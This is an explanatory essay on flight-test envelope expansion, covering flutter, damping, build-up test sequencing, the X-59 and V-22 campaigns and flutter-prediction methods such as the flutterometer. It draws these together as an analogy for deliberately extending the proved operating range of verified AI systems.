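# Flight-test envelope expansion and its use for extending the operating range of verified AI systems

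## What a flight envelope is and why it is opened in steps

A flight envelope is the set of conditions, chiefly combinations of speed, altitude and load, in which a crew may fly a given aircraft. Designers calculate it before the aircraft is built, but their calculations are never exact, so test crews have to find out in flight how accurate they are. In this procedure, called envelope expansion, crews start well inside the envelope, where unexpected behaviour is least likely, and work outwards in small measured steps, checking each result against the prediction before they fly the next. A similar problem arises for an AI system whose safety rests on a mathematical proof, because the proof holds under stated conditions and someone will eventually want to use the system outside them.

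### The envelope and its edges

On a graph with airspeed along the bottom and altitude up the side, the region in which a typical aircraft can hold level flight looks like an upside-down U. The left edge is the stall speed, below which the wing no longer makes enough lift to carry the aircraft's weight. Air thins with height, so the wing has to move faster to make the same lift, and the left edge leans to the right as it rises. The top is the ceiling, where the engine has no power to spare for climbing. The right edge is the speed at which drag equals the engine's maximum thrust. A pilot can exceed this speed by diving, so the engine alone does not set a safe limit.

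Several things limit the flight envelope. A wing can carry only so many times the aircraft's weight before it bends permanently or breaks, which limits how hard the pilot may turn or pull up at a given speed. Engines are limited by temperature and by the air available at great height. In some conditions the rudder, elevators or ailerons are too weak to stop a motion that has begun. The structure may also flutter, which means that it starts to vibrate and the airflow strengthens the vibration. Flutter can destroy an aircraft in seconds, whereas a pilot who slows towards a stall usually feels it coming and can lower the nose.

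The envelope has axes other than speed and altitude, because a speed that is safe in one configuration of the aircraft may be unsafe in another. In its work on flying-wing aircraft, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) found that the flutter speed clearly depends on the centre of gravity, which moves with the payload. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995), a NASA report, says that certain combinations of underwing loads caused sustained oscillations on the F-16, F-18 and F-111 fighters.

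Engineers distinguish three envelopes. The design envelope is the whole region they designed the aircraft for. The cleared envelope is the part of it that testing has so far shown to be safe. The operational envelope is the part that crews use for a particular job. MODUK's *DEF STAN 00-970* (1999), a British military standard, calls for separate operational envelopes for phases such as cruising, terrain following and weapon delivery. These operational envelopes all lie inside a wider service envelope, which is set by structural or aerodynamic limits rather than by the mission. The cleared envelope changes as evidence arrives. A joint US Air Force and Navy bulletin on strength testing (USAF/USN, 2006) bases the flight limits during a test programme partly on how much structural data the engineers already have.

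After a first flight, the cleared envelope is tiny. The Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA) reminds amateur builders that they probably made that flight with half the fuel and hardly any payload. They know that the aircraft flies and that they can more or less control it, but they still have to find out how it behaves at full weight and whether its centre of gravity then stays within limits.

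### Flutter and damping

Pull the tip of a wing down, let go, and it swings up and down for a while before it settles. Damping is the rate at which the swing dies away. For a simple, lightly damped vibration of frequency f, the displacement after time t is roughly

x(t) = A · e^(−2πζft) · cos(2πft),

where A is the size of the first swing and ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio. With ζ = 0.03, each swing is about 83 percent as large as the one before. With ζ = 0 the swing never dies. With ζ = −0.03, at ten swings a second, the vibration grows more than sixfold every second until something else limits it or the structure breaks. Flutter begins where damping passes through zero.

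Damping can turn negative because a wing twists as well as bends. The teaching site Exploring Structural Dynamics describes one cycle. The nose of the wing section tilts up, lift increases, and the section rises. By the top of the rise, the wing's resistance to twisting has brought the nose back to level. As the section starts back down, the nose tilts below level, so the air pushes the section further down than it would have gone by itself. The twist runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the rise and fall, so the extra force always points the way the wing is already moving and adds energy every cycle. Above the flutter speed, this mechanism adds more energy than the structure and the surrounding air can remove.

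Fast aircraft are the most exposed, though Kehoe notes that home-built aircraft have fluttered at 55 miles an hour.

### From the speed run to the stepped test

The first recorded case of flutter dates from 1916, on the Handley Page O/400, a British bomber. Its two elevators moved independently, and their motion coupled with twisting of the fuselage. Engineers cured it by joining the elevators with a tube. For years afterwards, according to Kehoe, nobody ran formal flutter tests on full-scale aircraft. Crews flew to maximum speed and observed whether the structure stayed stable.

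By the 1930s German engineers also had a ground test. They hung the aircraft on elastic supports, shook it, and used the resonant frequencies to calculate a critical speed. The formula included an empirical factor that ranged from 0.89 to 1.15 for wings, enough by itself to change the result by nearly 30 percent. Schlippe (1936), in *The Question of Spontaneous Wing Oscillations*, reports that the regulations allowed for this uncertainty by capping the permitted speed at 75 percent of the calculated critical speed. Many aircraft could not stay within that limit, and the rules required them to make a test flight at one and a half times their level-flight speed. The most dangerous test flights were therefore required of the aircraft with the smallest margins.

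Von Schlippe, who worked at the aircraft maker Junkers, saw that such a flight was dangerous because no oscillation is visible below the flutter speed, so an aircraft can feel steady even when it is very close to disaster. In 1935 he first tried making the aircraft vibrate on purpose, using an electric motor that spun an off-centre weight inside the structure. At each airspeed the crew ran the motor through the range of frequencies and recorded the largest response, then flew a little faster and repeated the test. These peaks rise more and more steeply as the aircraft approaches the flutter speed, so an engineer can plot them against airspeed and estimate the flutter speed without reaching it. Von Schlippe compared this with finding the load at which a thin bar buckles by watching how it bends under smaller loads.

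The equations show why the shaking is indispensable. The amplitude A of the response satisfies

A² = Z²P² / (r² + i²),

where P is the shaking force and Z changes only slightly with speed. The terms r and i depend on the airspeed and the shaking frequency, and both reach zero at the flutter condition. As they shrink, A grows without limit. But set P to zero and A is zero at every speed short of flutter, however close the aircraft has come. There is a trap in the curve as well. As airspeed rises from zero the peaks at first get smaller, because the moving air adds damping, and only later do they grow. A crew that gave up measuring early would conclude that the aircraft was getting safer with speed.

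The method did well in its first trials. In a wind tunnel test of a model wing 60 centimetres long, the curve indicated a critical speed of 24 metres a second, and flutter began at that speed. For the tail of a Junkers Ju 86, it indicated a speed at which oscillations had occurred by accident on an earlier flight. The crew then flew the same aircraft, with balance weights on its rudders, to 400 kilometres an hour and found no sustained rise in the curve.

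Junkers still lost an aircraft in February 1938, when the first Ju 90, a large transport, broke up near Dessau during over-speed tests. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Junkers Ju-90V1 D-AALU, Monday 7 February 1938*, the pilot and one engineer bailed out and a second engineer died. Kehoe gives the probable causes as inadequate excitation and inadequate measurement of the response, which are faults in the equipment more than in the idea of approaching the limit in steps. American engineers tried the technique on a Cessna AT-8 in 1941 and, in Kehoe's words, escaped destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins".

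Flutter testing is still dangerous, and Kehoe gives three reasons. Crews have to fly close to the flutter speed before any sign of flutter appears, damping trends from lower speeds do not extrapolate accurately to higher ones, and stability can disappear within a few knots. The first two are reasons to increase speed in small steps, since each new test has to lie within the short range over which the trend holds. Small steps help less with the third, because if stability drops over a speed range narrower than the step, data from the last safe point will not show it. Crews need some other reason, usually a calculation, to believe that no such drop lies just ahead.

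The modern procedure repeats the same steps at each test point, which is a set of flight conditions together with the manoeuvre and measurements to make there. Engineers first predict how the aircraft will behave at the point. The crew then flies to it by a small step from conditions already cleared and applies an excitation, a deliberate disturbance strong enough to make the structure respond. Radio links carry the response to the ground, where computers estimate its frequency and damping. The engineers compare these estimates with the prediction and correct the model where the two differ, which is called model correlation. The test director then decides whether to go on, based partly on stop criteria. These are conditions, such as damping below a set minimum, that the team wrote down beforehand and that halt the test or the whole expansion if the aircraft meets them. Each point that passes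 enlarges the cleared envelope. In this build-up approach, the team orders the points from lower to higher risk and uses each result to decide whether to fly the next.

### A proof has an envelope too

A verified AI system has a proof that it meets a safety specification, given stated assumptions about the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three parts that such a proof needs. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof covering every input or a weaker guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

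Everything depends on the words "relative to the world model". Take a small delivery vehicle that can see obstacles 15 metres ahead. The specification is that it always stops in time for a stationary obstacle. The world model says that the vehicle travels at no more than 10 metres a second, that it reacts within half a second, and that the friction coefficient between tyre and road is at least 0.7. The stopping distance is the distance covered while reacting plus the braking distance,

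d = vt + v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, t the reaction time, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. At the limits of the model this comes to 5 + 7.3 = 12.3 metres, and the proof goes through. On ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same vehicle needs about 56 metres. Nobody has made a mistake in the mathematics. The theorem was about dry roads.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to record where it applies. They also want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs, because its assumptions "may hold only part of the time". In their most ambitious version, engineers would verify a system against the laws of physics and specify that it must never leave the domain in which those laws are known to be accurate. The proof would then have to establish, among other things, that the system stays inside that domain, which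 is its envelope.

The guarantee can also include doubt about the model as a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound falls to only about 37 percent over 10,000 steps. ε is itself estimated under particular conditions, and the estimate can't be relied on under others.

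The world may be too complicated for any such model. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. I find this persuasive as far as it goes, since engineers can only test an assumption that someone has stated.

Stating it is only the start, however. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that a world model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can spread into unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models that agents keep refining as they meet new conditions and that a verifier can still analyse. The edge of the proved region would then move during use, and someone would have to keep track of it.

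### Deliberate and silent extension

The operating range of an AI system is the set of conditions in which its operator allows it to act. The operator can widen this range, which for automated vehicles is usually called the operational design domain.

Suppose the delivery firm wants to deliberately extend its operating range so that it can work through the winter. It declares that it will operate on packed snow, changes the friction assumption from 0.7 to 0.3, and runs the proof again. The proof fails at 10 metres a second but succeeds at 8, where the vehicle needs 14.9 of its 15 metres to stop. The firm lowers the speed limit and tests on progressively more slippery surfaces to check whether 0.3 was a reasonable figure. It may also add run-time assurance, a simple trusted monitor that takes over from the complex controller near a limit. In this case, the monitor would slow the vehicle when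 the wheels begin to slip.

The firm may also simply keep driving when the snow comes. This is silent extension, which means use beyond the tested or proved range with no declared decision, no new analysis and no new tests. It can happen without recklessness. The dispatchers may never have opened the file that contains the friction figure, and the first snowy days may pass without an obstacle in the road. It can also happen without a new vehicle or route, when engineers give an existing function more to do, as Boeing did on the 737 MAX. Sometimes the surroundings change instead. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record is no longer a guide once human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

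In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described how pressure to save money and effort pushes ordinary work towards the boundary of acceptable performance. He argued for making that boundary visible to the people who work near it.

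## Choosing the order and size of the steps

A flight envelope has at least six variables: speed, altitude, load factor, weight, centre of gravity and configuration. (Load factor, measured in g, is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight.) Five settings of each would give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A test team has to pick a small fraction of these and decide what order to fly them in.

### From an envelope to a list of points

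The first points are usually at a moderate speed and a comfortable height, well away from the stall, the structural limits and the ground. Starting from a point that has gone well, the team changes one variable at a time, so that if the aircraft behaves differently, the engineers know which change was responsible. This also keeps the number of test points small. With six variables, one central point plus four other settings of each variable comes to 25 points.

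However, changing one variable at a time misses interactions. A hard turn may damage a heavy aircraft even if that aircraft is safe in gentle flight and a lighter one is safe in the same turn. Teams therefore test combinations after testing each variable separately. In a workshop talk for the Flight Test Safety Committee, a pilot with 23 years on the V-22, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, described the order its team used for structural load tests. They began with manoeuvres about a single axis, such as straight pull-ups and roll reversals, and used the measured loads to set targets for the wind-up turn, which the pilot progressively tightens. The rolling pull-up came last. In that manoeuvre, the pilot banks 30 to 45 degrees, applies full thrust and rolls, using more sideways stick on each attempt until the stick reaches its stop. The pilot starts to add backward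 stick only after reaching that point.

The team also has to take its steps in the right variable. Test plans for the V-22 set out bands of weight and altitude, but the loads on its rotors depend on

L = nW/σ,

where n is the load factor, W the weight and σ the density of the air as a fraction of its sea-level value. Suppose a crew has flown at 1.5 g and 40,000 pounds at sea level, so that L is 60,000 pounds. They then try 2 g, 50,000 pounds and 10,000 feet, each time putting the other two variables back where they started. The highest L they meet is about 81,000 pounds. Each setting is now familiar, but all three together give about 135,000 pounds, two-thirds more than anything the crew has flown.

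The V-22 team made a mistake of this kind while testing small tabs glued to the rotor blades to improve hovering. On the second flight of the day, the crew returned to the same planned band of weight and altitude. But the aircraft was heavier than before, so L jumped although the plan showed no step, and the first wind-up turn badly overloaded the rotor. The tabs had also unexpectedly made the vibrating part of the load grow much faster than the steady part. That turn used up much of the fatigue life of the rotor's gimbal, the joint on which the hub tilts. Afterwards the team realised that they had not done the fatigue calculation for the previous day's flying. The pilot advises starting each flight at the value of L where the last one stopped, wherever that falls in the planned band.

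### Building up the load

For structural loads, the sizes of the largest steps are written into military rules. Their reference point is the design limit load, the greatest load that the designers expect the aircraft to meet in service. The structure has to survive 1.5 times as much. In its current rules, which it shares with the Navy, the USAF (2022) ties the permitted fraction of the limit load to the evidence that the engineers hold:

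| Evidence of strength and loads | Highest first limit | Highest later limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and basic ground tests only | 40% | 40% |
| Static test of a separate airframe, no live load monitoring | 64% | 64% |
| Proof test of the aircraft itself, no live load monitoring | 70% | 70% |
| Static test of a separate airframe, live load monitoring | 80% | 100% |

The 40 percent comes from statistics on airframes that broke unexpectedly in static tests. Engineers calculate the other figures by multiplying by a factor below 1 for each thing they don't yet know. Suppose a separate airframe has carried 150 percent of the limit load on the ground. Dividing by the safety factor of 1.5 gives 100 percent. The engineers multiply this by 0.8 because nobody has checked the predicted loads in flight. If nobody will be watching the loads live, they multiply by 0.8 again, which leaves 64 percent.

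A well-instrumented aircraft goes to 80 percent load first, and to 100 percent only after measurements have confirmed the predicted loads. The older USAF/USN bulletin divided the flying into these two phases. Within each phase, the load goes up in increments, and the buying agency has to approve the criteria for continuing. Pilots never hit a test condition exactly, so engineers compare each measurement with the prediction for the conditions the crew actually flew.

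The USAF bulletin also explains why strength and loads each get a separate allowance. A 20 percent error in the predicted loads can make structural failure roughly 30 to 300 times as likely, and a 15 percent error in the predicted strength can make it 10 to 100 times as likely. Their effects roughly multiply, so both errors together can make failure 300 to 24,000 times as likely. A team that went straight to full load would therefore be relying on both analyses when a mistake in either would do the most harm.

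The same percentage limit allows some aircraft to manoeuvre much more than others. If load is proportional to g, a fighter designed for 7.5 g may pull 3 g when limited to 40 percent of its design load. A transport designed for 2.5 g may pull only 1 g, which is level flight, so it could not safely turn. The 2006 bulletin dealt with this by requiring every limit to allow a 2 g manoeuvre. For that transport, 2 g is 80 percent of the design load, so its builders would have to do the strength tests and fit the load monitoring before the first flight.

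### When low is not safe

A typical test plan goes from low to high load factor, from small to large control movements, and from low to high airspeed. Jespersen (2021), in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, argues that each of these sequences can put the more dangerous point first. Jespersen, a test pilot school instructor, uses examples from two training aircraft, the propeller-driven T-6B and the T-38C jet.

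The T-6B rolls slowly. If the pilot starts a full roll with a small movement of the stick, the aircraft spends a long time upside down and the nose drops so far that the roll ends in a steep dive. A large movement completes the roll quickly and leaves the aircraft in a more predictable attitude. Turning gently can also lead to a steeper attitude than turning hard. At full power and low altitude, the T-6B has so much spare power that the pilot may have to point the nose steeply upwards in a gentle turn to keep the speed down, while a harder turn can stay level.

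In the T-38C example, the aircraft responds sluggishly in pitch at low speed, so pilots get into the habit of moving the stick fast and far. At high speed the same movements can overstress the aircraft. Jespersen suggests starting at high speed and making the movements larger as the aircraft slows, because it is safer for a pilot to scale them up than down. The order should therefore also depend on how hard each point is to fly and what attitude the aircraft will be in when the point ends.

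The V-22 pilot told the Flight Test Safety Committee a similar story about altitude, which crews usually treat as a safety margin. A crew planned to slam the thrust lever back and forth three times, which could have stopped both engines. The pilot advised doing it at 10,000 feet, to leave room for a glide, but the crew stayed low, at the height of an ordinary landing circuit. One engine failed and caught fire, and the shock disconnected the blowers that cooled the gearboxes. By the time the crew landed, the gearboxes had melted. The pilot believed they would have lost the aircraft if they had started from 10,000 feet. That doesn't make the original advice wrong, since a double engine failure near the ground could also have killed them. The safer altitude depended on which failure happened first, and nobody had foreseen that the blowers would disconnect.

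Jespersen's examples are convincing partly because instructors know these two aircraft so well. Starting fast in a T-38C means starting where a clumsy control movement does the most damage, which is sensible only because earlier crews have established how strong the aircraft is at that speed. On a prototype, working from low speed to high is still the better first guess, especially for flutter and structural loads. Jespersen would also keep the envelope as the main consideration, but wants teams to be ready to change the order as they learn how the aircraft behaves.

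### The X-59 from first flight to Mach 1.53

The X-59 is an experimental aircraft that Lockheed Martin built for NASA to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a boom. It is designed to fly at Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound, at 55,000 feet. Its first flight, on 28 October 2025, lasted 67 minutes and reached only 230 miles an hour and 12,000 feet, according to AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026).

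Technicians then removed the engine, part of the tail, the seat and more than 70 panels for inspection. For the second flight, in March 2026, NASA (2026) planned to start at a condition from the first flight, to confirm that the aircraft still behaved as it had before the maintenance, and only then to try 260 miles an hour at 20,000 feet. The test pilot Jim Less said speed and altitude could increase from there "in small, measured chunks". The second flight ended early, but the trade publication AIN (2026) reported that the team was preparing for the fifth by the end of the month. By 28 April, the aircraft had made nine flights and reached about 43,000 feet and about Mach 0.95 (Lockheed Martin, *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion*, 2026).

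The crews then returned to lower and slower conditions. NASA (2026) lists the goals of this first block of fifteen flights, which ran from March to the end of May. The crew retracted the landing gear for the first time. Engineers collected data on the fuel, hydraulic and environmental systems, and on the cameras and screen that replace the forward windscreen. Strain gauges recorded the forces on the structure. The team reviewed its progress in late May, before the supersonic flights. NASA describes the goals in general terms and gives no pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how close any result came to stopping the tests.

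The supersonic flights came quickly. On 5 June, Less flew at about Mach 1.1. *NASA X-59 Makes First Supersonic Flight* (Ryan, 2026) describes that flight as mainly a test of handling below and above the speed of sound. NASA (2026) dates another flight to 10 June. Two days later, the aircraft reached Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet on one flight (Ryan, 2026, *NASA X-59 Hits Planned Supersonic Test Conditions*).

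The last of these steps looks smaller when measured by dynamic pressure than by speed and altitude, both of which increased greatly within a week. Dynamic pressure is half the air density times the square of the speed, and it sets the general scale of the air's forces on the structure. The values below assume a standard atmosphere and that the crew reached each speed at the altitude shown.

| Flight | Speed and altitude | Dynamic pressure |
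|---|---|---|
| First flight, 28 October 2025 | 230 mph, 12,000 ft | 4.5 kPa |
| Plan for the second flight, March 2026 | 260 mph, 20,000 ft | 4.4 kPa |
| By 28 April | Mach 0.95, 43,000 ft | 10.3 kPa |
| 5 June | Mach 1.1, 43,400 ft | 13.5 kPa |
| 12 June | Mach 1.4, 55,000 ft | 12.5 kPa |

On 5 June the crew passed the speed of sound at almost the same altitude they had already flown, so speed was the main thing that changed, and the dynamic pressure rose by nearly a third. On 12 June they flew faster, but in much thinner air, and the dynamic pressure fell slightly. The team therefore reached the higher Mach number without putting much more general air pressure on the structure than the week before, though flutter and control also depend on Mach number. The plan for the second flight has the same pattern. NASA's announcements don't give this as the reason for the order, and any aircraft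 that climbs as it accelerates gets some of the same benefit.

More than twenty flights after 12 June raised the top speed by only Mach 0.13. On the 25th flight, on 21 August, the crew flew at Mach 1.2 and about 49,000 feet, slower and lower than in June. NASA (2026) explained that the aircraft had reached its target cruise condition relatively early and that much of the remaining work was checking the rest of the envelope, including the "low and slow" end. Flying qualities, stability margin and loads had all matched the predictions closely. Between flights the team made small changes to the control software and removed some false cautions. By 30 October, AIN reported, the aircraft had made more than 40 flights and reached Mach 1.53 and just over 56,000 feet. The plan in late May had been to reach Mach 1.6 and 60,000 feet in the next block of flights.

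A fast, high flight clears little more than the path the aircraft took to get there. The crews who later fly the X-59 over towns will also have to descend, slow down, turn and land, so the campaign must test those conditions too. This makes it look slow to anyone who follows only the speed and altitude records.

### What a smaller step costs

Smaller steps mean more test points, and each point exposes the crew and the aircraft to some risk, however small the step. The V-22 pilot who spoke to the Flight Test Safety Committee had seen this problem at 55 knots, where the rotors carry most of the weight and their rubber bearings heat up. When the team took too many small steps, the bearings overheated before the crew reached the point they had come to measure. The pilot suggests that if a test will end with the stick fully over, the first movement might be one inch instead of half an inch. Steps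 should be smaller near the limit, especially where the V-22's load-limiting software starts to intervene and the aircraft's response stops being proportional to the stick movement. NASA followed the same pattern on the X-56A, a small uncrewed aircraft for flutter research, with steps of 10 knots and then 5.

A rough model explains the pattern. Suppose that every test point carries a fixed risk p, from engine failures and the like, and that a step of size s adds a risk cs², because a long step can carry the aircraft well past a limit that nobody has seen. To cross a range D takes D/s steps, so the total risk is about

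R = (D/s)(p + cs²) = D(p/s + cs),

which is smallest when s = √(p/c). Well inside the envelope c is small and the best step is long. Where c is a hundred times larger, the best step is a tenth as long. Nobody knows c near an untested edge, so the formula can't tell a team how many knots to add, although some algorithms for automated controllers do work out the next step from measurements.

The square in the model matters because if a step twice as long were only twice as dangerous, small steps would have no advantage, and the fixed risk would favour crossing the whole range at once. Small steps are safer because they give the team a chance to notice trouble and stop. A team that flies the next point before reading the last result still takes the fixed risk of each extra flight but gets little of this protection, as the V-22 team discovered with its blade tabs. The X-59 team began flying twice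 in a day during the spring, and made this increasingly routine. This saves calendar time but leaves less time for analysis between flights.

The other way to reduce exposure is to leave points out. A test plan usually includes some points chosen before the engineers knew how the aircraft would behave, and the V-22 pilot recommends dropping any whose data nobody needs any more, even if they are low in risk. Sometimes the crew drops a point that is still needed. One series of landing tests required the V-22 to touch down at a vertical speed of 12 feet a second. At 10 feet a second and 100 knots, the aircraft bounced and shook so badly that the pilot refused to go further and told the engineers to extrapolate. This spared the crew the hardest landings, but the energy of the descent rises with the square of the vertical speed. At 12 feet a second the aircraft would have to absorb 44 percent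 more of that energy than in any landing the crew had made, and the engineers had to rely on calculation alone for the difference.

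## Predicting where the limit lies

When the V-22 pilot refused to land any harder, the engineers had to calculate the last two feet per second instead of testing them. Flutter-test crews need a similar estimate at every step, because the only sure way to find the flutter speed is to reach it, and that may destroy the aircraft. They want the estimate while still well below the limit, so they can judge how much margin remains and how large the next step can be.

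Kehoe attributes the hazard of flutter testing to late warning, unreliable damping trends and sudden loss of stability. These also make the limit hard to predict. Some prediction methods fit a curve to flight measurements and extend it to the point of instability. Others start from a mathematical model of the aircraft and use the measurements to estimate how wrong the model may be.

### Gradual and sudden flutter

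Damping trends sometimes give enough warning. Kehoe describes tests of a KC-135 tanker with winglets, in which two vibrations at 2.6 and 3.0 hertz began to interact as the aircraft flew faster. The damping fell gradually, and the team stopped when going faster was no longer safe. On an F-16 with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the damping readings gave a close estimate of the speed at which damping reached zero and the vibration stopped dying away. The crew could fly to that speed and return to check the estimate, because the vibration on that aircraft grew only to a limited size.

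Both are favourable cases. Kehoe doubted that the same techniques could predict a sudden loss of damping between two test points in time to avoid flutter. Engineers analyse the measurements only while the aircraft holds a steady condition. While the pilot accelerates to the next test point, they watch the traces and rely on experience. Kehoe considered this acceleration the most critical part of the expansion, and crews have to repeat it many times. The F-14 needed 489 shaker sweeps to clear its basic flutter envelope, and the Gulfstream III business jet needed 177.

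Damping can stay steady as speed rises and then drop suddenly because of how two vibrations interact. The wing's bending and twisting are modes, patterns of vibration that each have their own frequency. While these frequencies are far apart, the force from one mode reinforces the other's motion for a few cycles and opposes it for the next few, so little energy passes between them. The airflow changes both frequencies as the speed rises. Once they are close together, the forces stay in step with the motion, and one mode can gain energy on every cycle. Damping readings taken at lower speeds, before this begins, contain little information about how quickly it will develop.

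### Extending the damping curve

The most common way to predict flutter, as Lind (2003) explains in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, is to fit a curve to the damping readings and find the speed at which it reaches zero. A typical choice is a quadratic,

ζ(V) = a + bV + cV²,

where ζ is the damping ratio and V the airspeed.

Take an invented example. An aircraft has damping of 4.0, 4.1 and 3.9 percent at 250, 300 and 350 knots. A quadratic through these readings reaches zero near 553 knots, so flutter seems to be about 200 knots away. The crew then measures 2.6 percent at 400 knots and 1.2 percent at 430. Fitting a new quadratic to all the readings after each flight gives these predictions:

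| Fastest reading so far | Damping there | Predicted flutter speed |
|---|---|---|
| 350 knots | 3.9% | 553 knots |
| 400 knots | 2.6% | 467 knots |
| 430 knots | 1.2% | 456 knots |

A single new reading has lowered the prediction by 86 knots. A safety margin might not have helped. NASA's technology magazine Tech Briefs describes a 15 percent margin for error at the edge of the envelope. Taking 15 percent off the first prediction would have cleared this aircraft to 470 knots, 14 knots above the final estimate of the flutter speed. The step size matters too. The crew went from 400 to 430 knots, and another step of the same size would take them to 460, also above the final estimate.

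Small measurement errors have large effects when extrapolating this far. If the reading at 350 knots had been 4.0 percent instead of 3.9, the first prediction would have been 620 knots. With 3.8 percent, it would have been 514 knots. With 4.3 percent, the curve would have bent upwards and never reached zero, so it would have predicted no limit. A quadratic passes exactly through any three points, so the fit cannot show that one of them is wrong.

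Errors of this size are realistic, because damping is the hardest property of a vibration to measure. In *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation*, Dessena, Pontillo and colleagues (2025) used three algorithms to extract frequencies and damping from one set of ground vibration tests on a flexible model wing. They then put each set of values into the same simple flutter model. They used one algorithm as the benchmark, and the flutter speeds from the other two differed from its speeds by up to 3 percent and 5 percent. They didn't fly the wing to flutter, so these figures measure disagreement between the algorithms, not error. The real error could be larger, because all three sets of values went through the same simplified model.

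### A margin that uses frequency as well

In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed extending a different quantity, which NASA later used on the X-56A. Their flutter margin combines the damping of two modes with their frequencies. The combined motion of the two modes has a characteristic polynomial,

s⁴ + A₃s³ + A₂s² + A₁s + A₀,

and engineers can calculate its coefficients from the frequencies and decay rates that they measure. Routh's criterion, a standard test of whether such a motion dies away, requires among other things that

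F = A₂(A₁/A₃) − (A₁/A₃)² − A₀

is greater than zero. F is the flutter margin, and it reaches zero when either mode loses its damping. For lightly damped modes the expression reduces to roughly

F ≈ (ω₂² − ω₁²)² · β₁β₂ / (β₁ + β₂)²,

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the frequencies and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which the two modes die away.

F therefore shrinks as the frequencies approach each other, even if the damping stays the same. Suppose two equally damped modes start at 14 and 22 hertz and move to 16 and 20 hertz as the aircraft flies faster. F falls to about a quarter of its earlier value, with no change in the damping readings. This is why F tends to fall more smoothly than damping and can give an earlier warning.

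To predict flutter, engineers measure F at several test points and fit

F = f₀ + f₁q + f₂q²,

where q is the dynamic pressure. They solve for the q at which F is zero and convert it to a speed. The quadratic has a basis in theory, which the damping curve lacks, but the theory assumes that the air forces respond instantly to the wing's motion. In reality they lag behind it. *Data-Driven Flutter Suppression via HODMD, DMDc and Constrained MPC* (2026) shows how much this can matter in a calculation. For one simulated configuration, a model with instant air forces put flutter at 30.1 metres a second, and a model that included the lag put it at 45.4. The flutter margin suffers less from the assumption, because engineers measure F and take only the shape of the curve from theory.

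Engineers also have to choose which two modes to use. *Flutter Margins for Multimode Unstable Couplings* compared predictions from ten pairs of modes and found that only one pair's predictions were accurate at every test point. An engineer who doesn't know in advance which modes will combine needs a model to choose them, so even this method doesn't rely on measurement alone.

The measured frequencies and decay rates also vary from one reading to the next. *Flutter-margin method accounting for modal parameter uncertainties* therefore uses all the good readings to build a histogram of possible flutter speeds. A spread is more useful than a single number because equal errors in the reading have unequal effects on the prediction. In the invented damping example, readings of 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0 percent at 350 knots gave predicted flutter speeds of 514, 553 and 620 knots. The larger effect is also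 the dangerous one, because it makes the predicted flutter speed too high.

### The flutterometer

Rick Lind and Martin Brenner of NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center developed the flutterometer, a tool that estimates a worst-case flutter speed rather than the exact one. At each test point, it compares the aircraft's measured response to shaking with a theoretical model's prediction. It then lets the model's properties vary just enough that the range of predicted responses includes the measured one. Finally, it finds the lowest speed at which any of these versions of the model would flutter.

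Suppose a model predicts flutter at 500 knots, but its predictions match the measured response only if the structure's stiffness is allowed to differ from the designers' estimate by up to 10 percent in either direction. If every stiffness changes by the same proportion and the air's compressibility has little effect, the flutter speed varies with the square root of the stiffness. The least stiff structure in the range would flutter at 500 × √0.9, or about 474 knots, and the crew would use that figure.

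The real tool varies many properties at once and cannot try every combination, so it uses a quantity from control theory, written μ. Engineers scale the permitted errors so that the largest has a size of 1, and μ is then 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that would make the model unstable. If μ is 0.5, the model could be wrong by up to twice as much as the measurements suggest and still be stable. The predicted flutter speed is the speed at which μ reaches 1.

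A 1999 article in Tech Briefs describes a trial on a simulated F/A-18 fighter at Mach 1.2. The model had 10 percent errors in its stiffnesses and assumed full fuel tanks, but the simulated aircraft grew lighter as it burned fuel, which changed its true flutter limit. The uncorrected model gave the wrong limit, while the flutterometer's limit stayed on the safe side of the true one.

This worst case covers only the kinds of error that the engineers included in the model. If the model leaves out a mode, or if an error affects the response only at higher speeds, the true aircraft may lie outside the range. The delivery vehicle's stopping proof failed on ice for a similar reason.

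### A wing built to flutter

Until 2001 engineers had little evidence of how well any of these methods worked in the air, because the flight tests that used them rarely came close to the flutter speed. NASA therefore built a small wing to fly until flutter destroyed it. *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* (Lind, Voracek and colleagues, 2002) describes the wing.

The wing was 18 inches long and weighed 2.66 pounds. An F-15 fighter carried it on a fixture under the fuselage. The designers intended the wing to flutter at Mach 0.80 and 10,000 feet, because the F-15 could fly there easily and this left room for many slower test points. They built it from fibreglass, carbon fibre and foam, with no large metal parts, so that the pieces would not damage the aircraft if the wing broke apart. Patches that change size under an electric voltage shook the wing, and three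 accelerometers in a boom at its tip recorded the response.

The wing flew four times in April 2001, according to a later article in Tech Briefs. Lind reports 21 test points between Mach 0.50 and 0.83 and between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. At each one, the crew recorded 30 seconds of response to natural turbulence and then shook the wing for 60 seconds. On the last flight it fluttered and broke at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, at an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots. (Equivalent airspeed is the speed at sea level that would give the same dynamic pressure.)

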